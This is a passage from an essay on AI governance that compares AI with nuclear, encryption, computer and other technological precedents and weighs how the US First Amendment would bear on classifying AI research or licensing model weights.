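The bombings of August 1945 left no doubt about what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recalls that leading researchers signed a letter ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. In 2025, by contrast, AI Frontiers considered it uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. Several writers in Hatz's review think this lack of consensus will make nuclear-style governance harder to achieve.

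The nuclear record suggests that consensus matters less than some think. Fear of Germany was enough to make the American government impose secrecy five years before anyone had seen a bomb explode. Even after Hiroshima, the great powers did not agree on international control. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues believe the superpowers accepted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only once each could destroy the other.

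A government may therefore control a technology at home while experts are still arguing about it, especially if it fears a rival. But a democratic government in peacetime usually has to persuade a legislature first, and in the United States it may also have to persuade a judge.

### What the US Constitution allows

The First Amendment limits some kinds of control over AI much more than others. Mark and Scher compare classifying AI research with requiring a license to release a model.

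Classification faces the harder legal test. To stop a publication in advance, the government has to show that it will cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. This test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government had classified it. In the *Progressive* case a district judge did block an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the bomb's destructive power was not in dispute. Mark and Scher doubt that a court would treat speculative harm from AI in the same way, even if the harm might be human extinction. The dispute over AI's dangers would therefore make it harder for the government to block publication.

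Licensing has better prospects. It would restrict a model's weights, which Mark and Scher think are less protected than algorithms because engineers discuss algorithms with one another, while weights only instruct a machine. Even if judges treated a model as speech, a licensing scheme could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government had to justify any refusal. If the unpublished framework of August 2026 became compulsory, it would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards.

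How a court treated the tests would depend largely on what they measured. If regulators judged a model by what it wrote, for example by whether it explained how to make a biological weapon, a court might apply its strictest standard, under which a rule must be narrowly drawn and serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, even though the government had not shown that the groups were about to attack.

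The lack of authorization from Congress is probably a bigger obstacle to licensing AI models than the Constitution's protection of speech. American courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic or political importance, and no statute plainly gives any agency the power to license these models. Even if an agency got that power, its rulemaking procedures might be too slow for the technology.

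These are predictions, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech. Chips are not speech under any legal theory, so they are the easiest part of AI for the government to restrict. Algorithms, to which Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress, are the part courts are most likely to protect. The First Amendment binds only American governments, and the Chinese government can classify or license whatever it likes.

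### Different features point to different precedents

Each row of the table pairs a feature of AI with the earlier technology that most resembles AI in that respect. The last column shows how that technology was treated in its first ten years.

| Feature of AI | Closest precedent | Early treatment of the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models are cheap to copy | Encryption software | Export licences, but free use at home |
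| Frontier training needs scarce equipment | Nuclear technology | Secrecy and state ownership |
| Uses in most of the economy | Computers | A general embargo on communist countries |
| Private firms made the key products | Transistors | The same embargo |
| Value grows by degrees | Aircraft | Rules on where pilots could fly |
| Researchers warn of dangers that others dispute | Genetic engineering | Safety conditions on public grants |
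| Governments want to keep an industrial lead | Cotton machinery | An export ban |

The same rows can be used to predict either tight control, by stressing the second and mentioning Oppenheimer, or little control, by stressing the third and fourth and talking about Silicon Valley. Counting the rows will not show which prediction is right, because the features are not equally important and another writer would choose different ones. Several matches are also loose. Aircraft improved gradually, but so did computers, and satellites need scarce equipment just as uranium enrichment does.

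Two of the rows have more evidence than the rest. Vermeer's study and the history of encryption suggest that control works best where there is something physical to count. The history of transistors and computers suggests that governments hesitate to restrict a product once a large civilian industry depends on it. AI has both features, the first of which favors control while the second works against it.

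The closest precedent for a single model can also change over time. A company trains the model in a known building full of expensive machines, which officials can find about as easily as an enrichment plant. Once the model is finished and running on the company's servers, it is more like the private imaging satellites of the 1990s, whose licences let the government halt sales. If the company or a thief then publishes the weights, the model is like PGP in 1991, with copies on computers in countries where the government has no authority.
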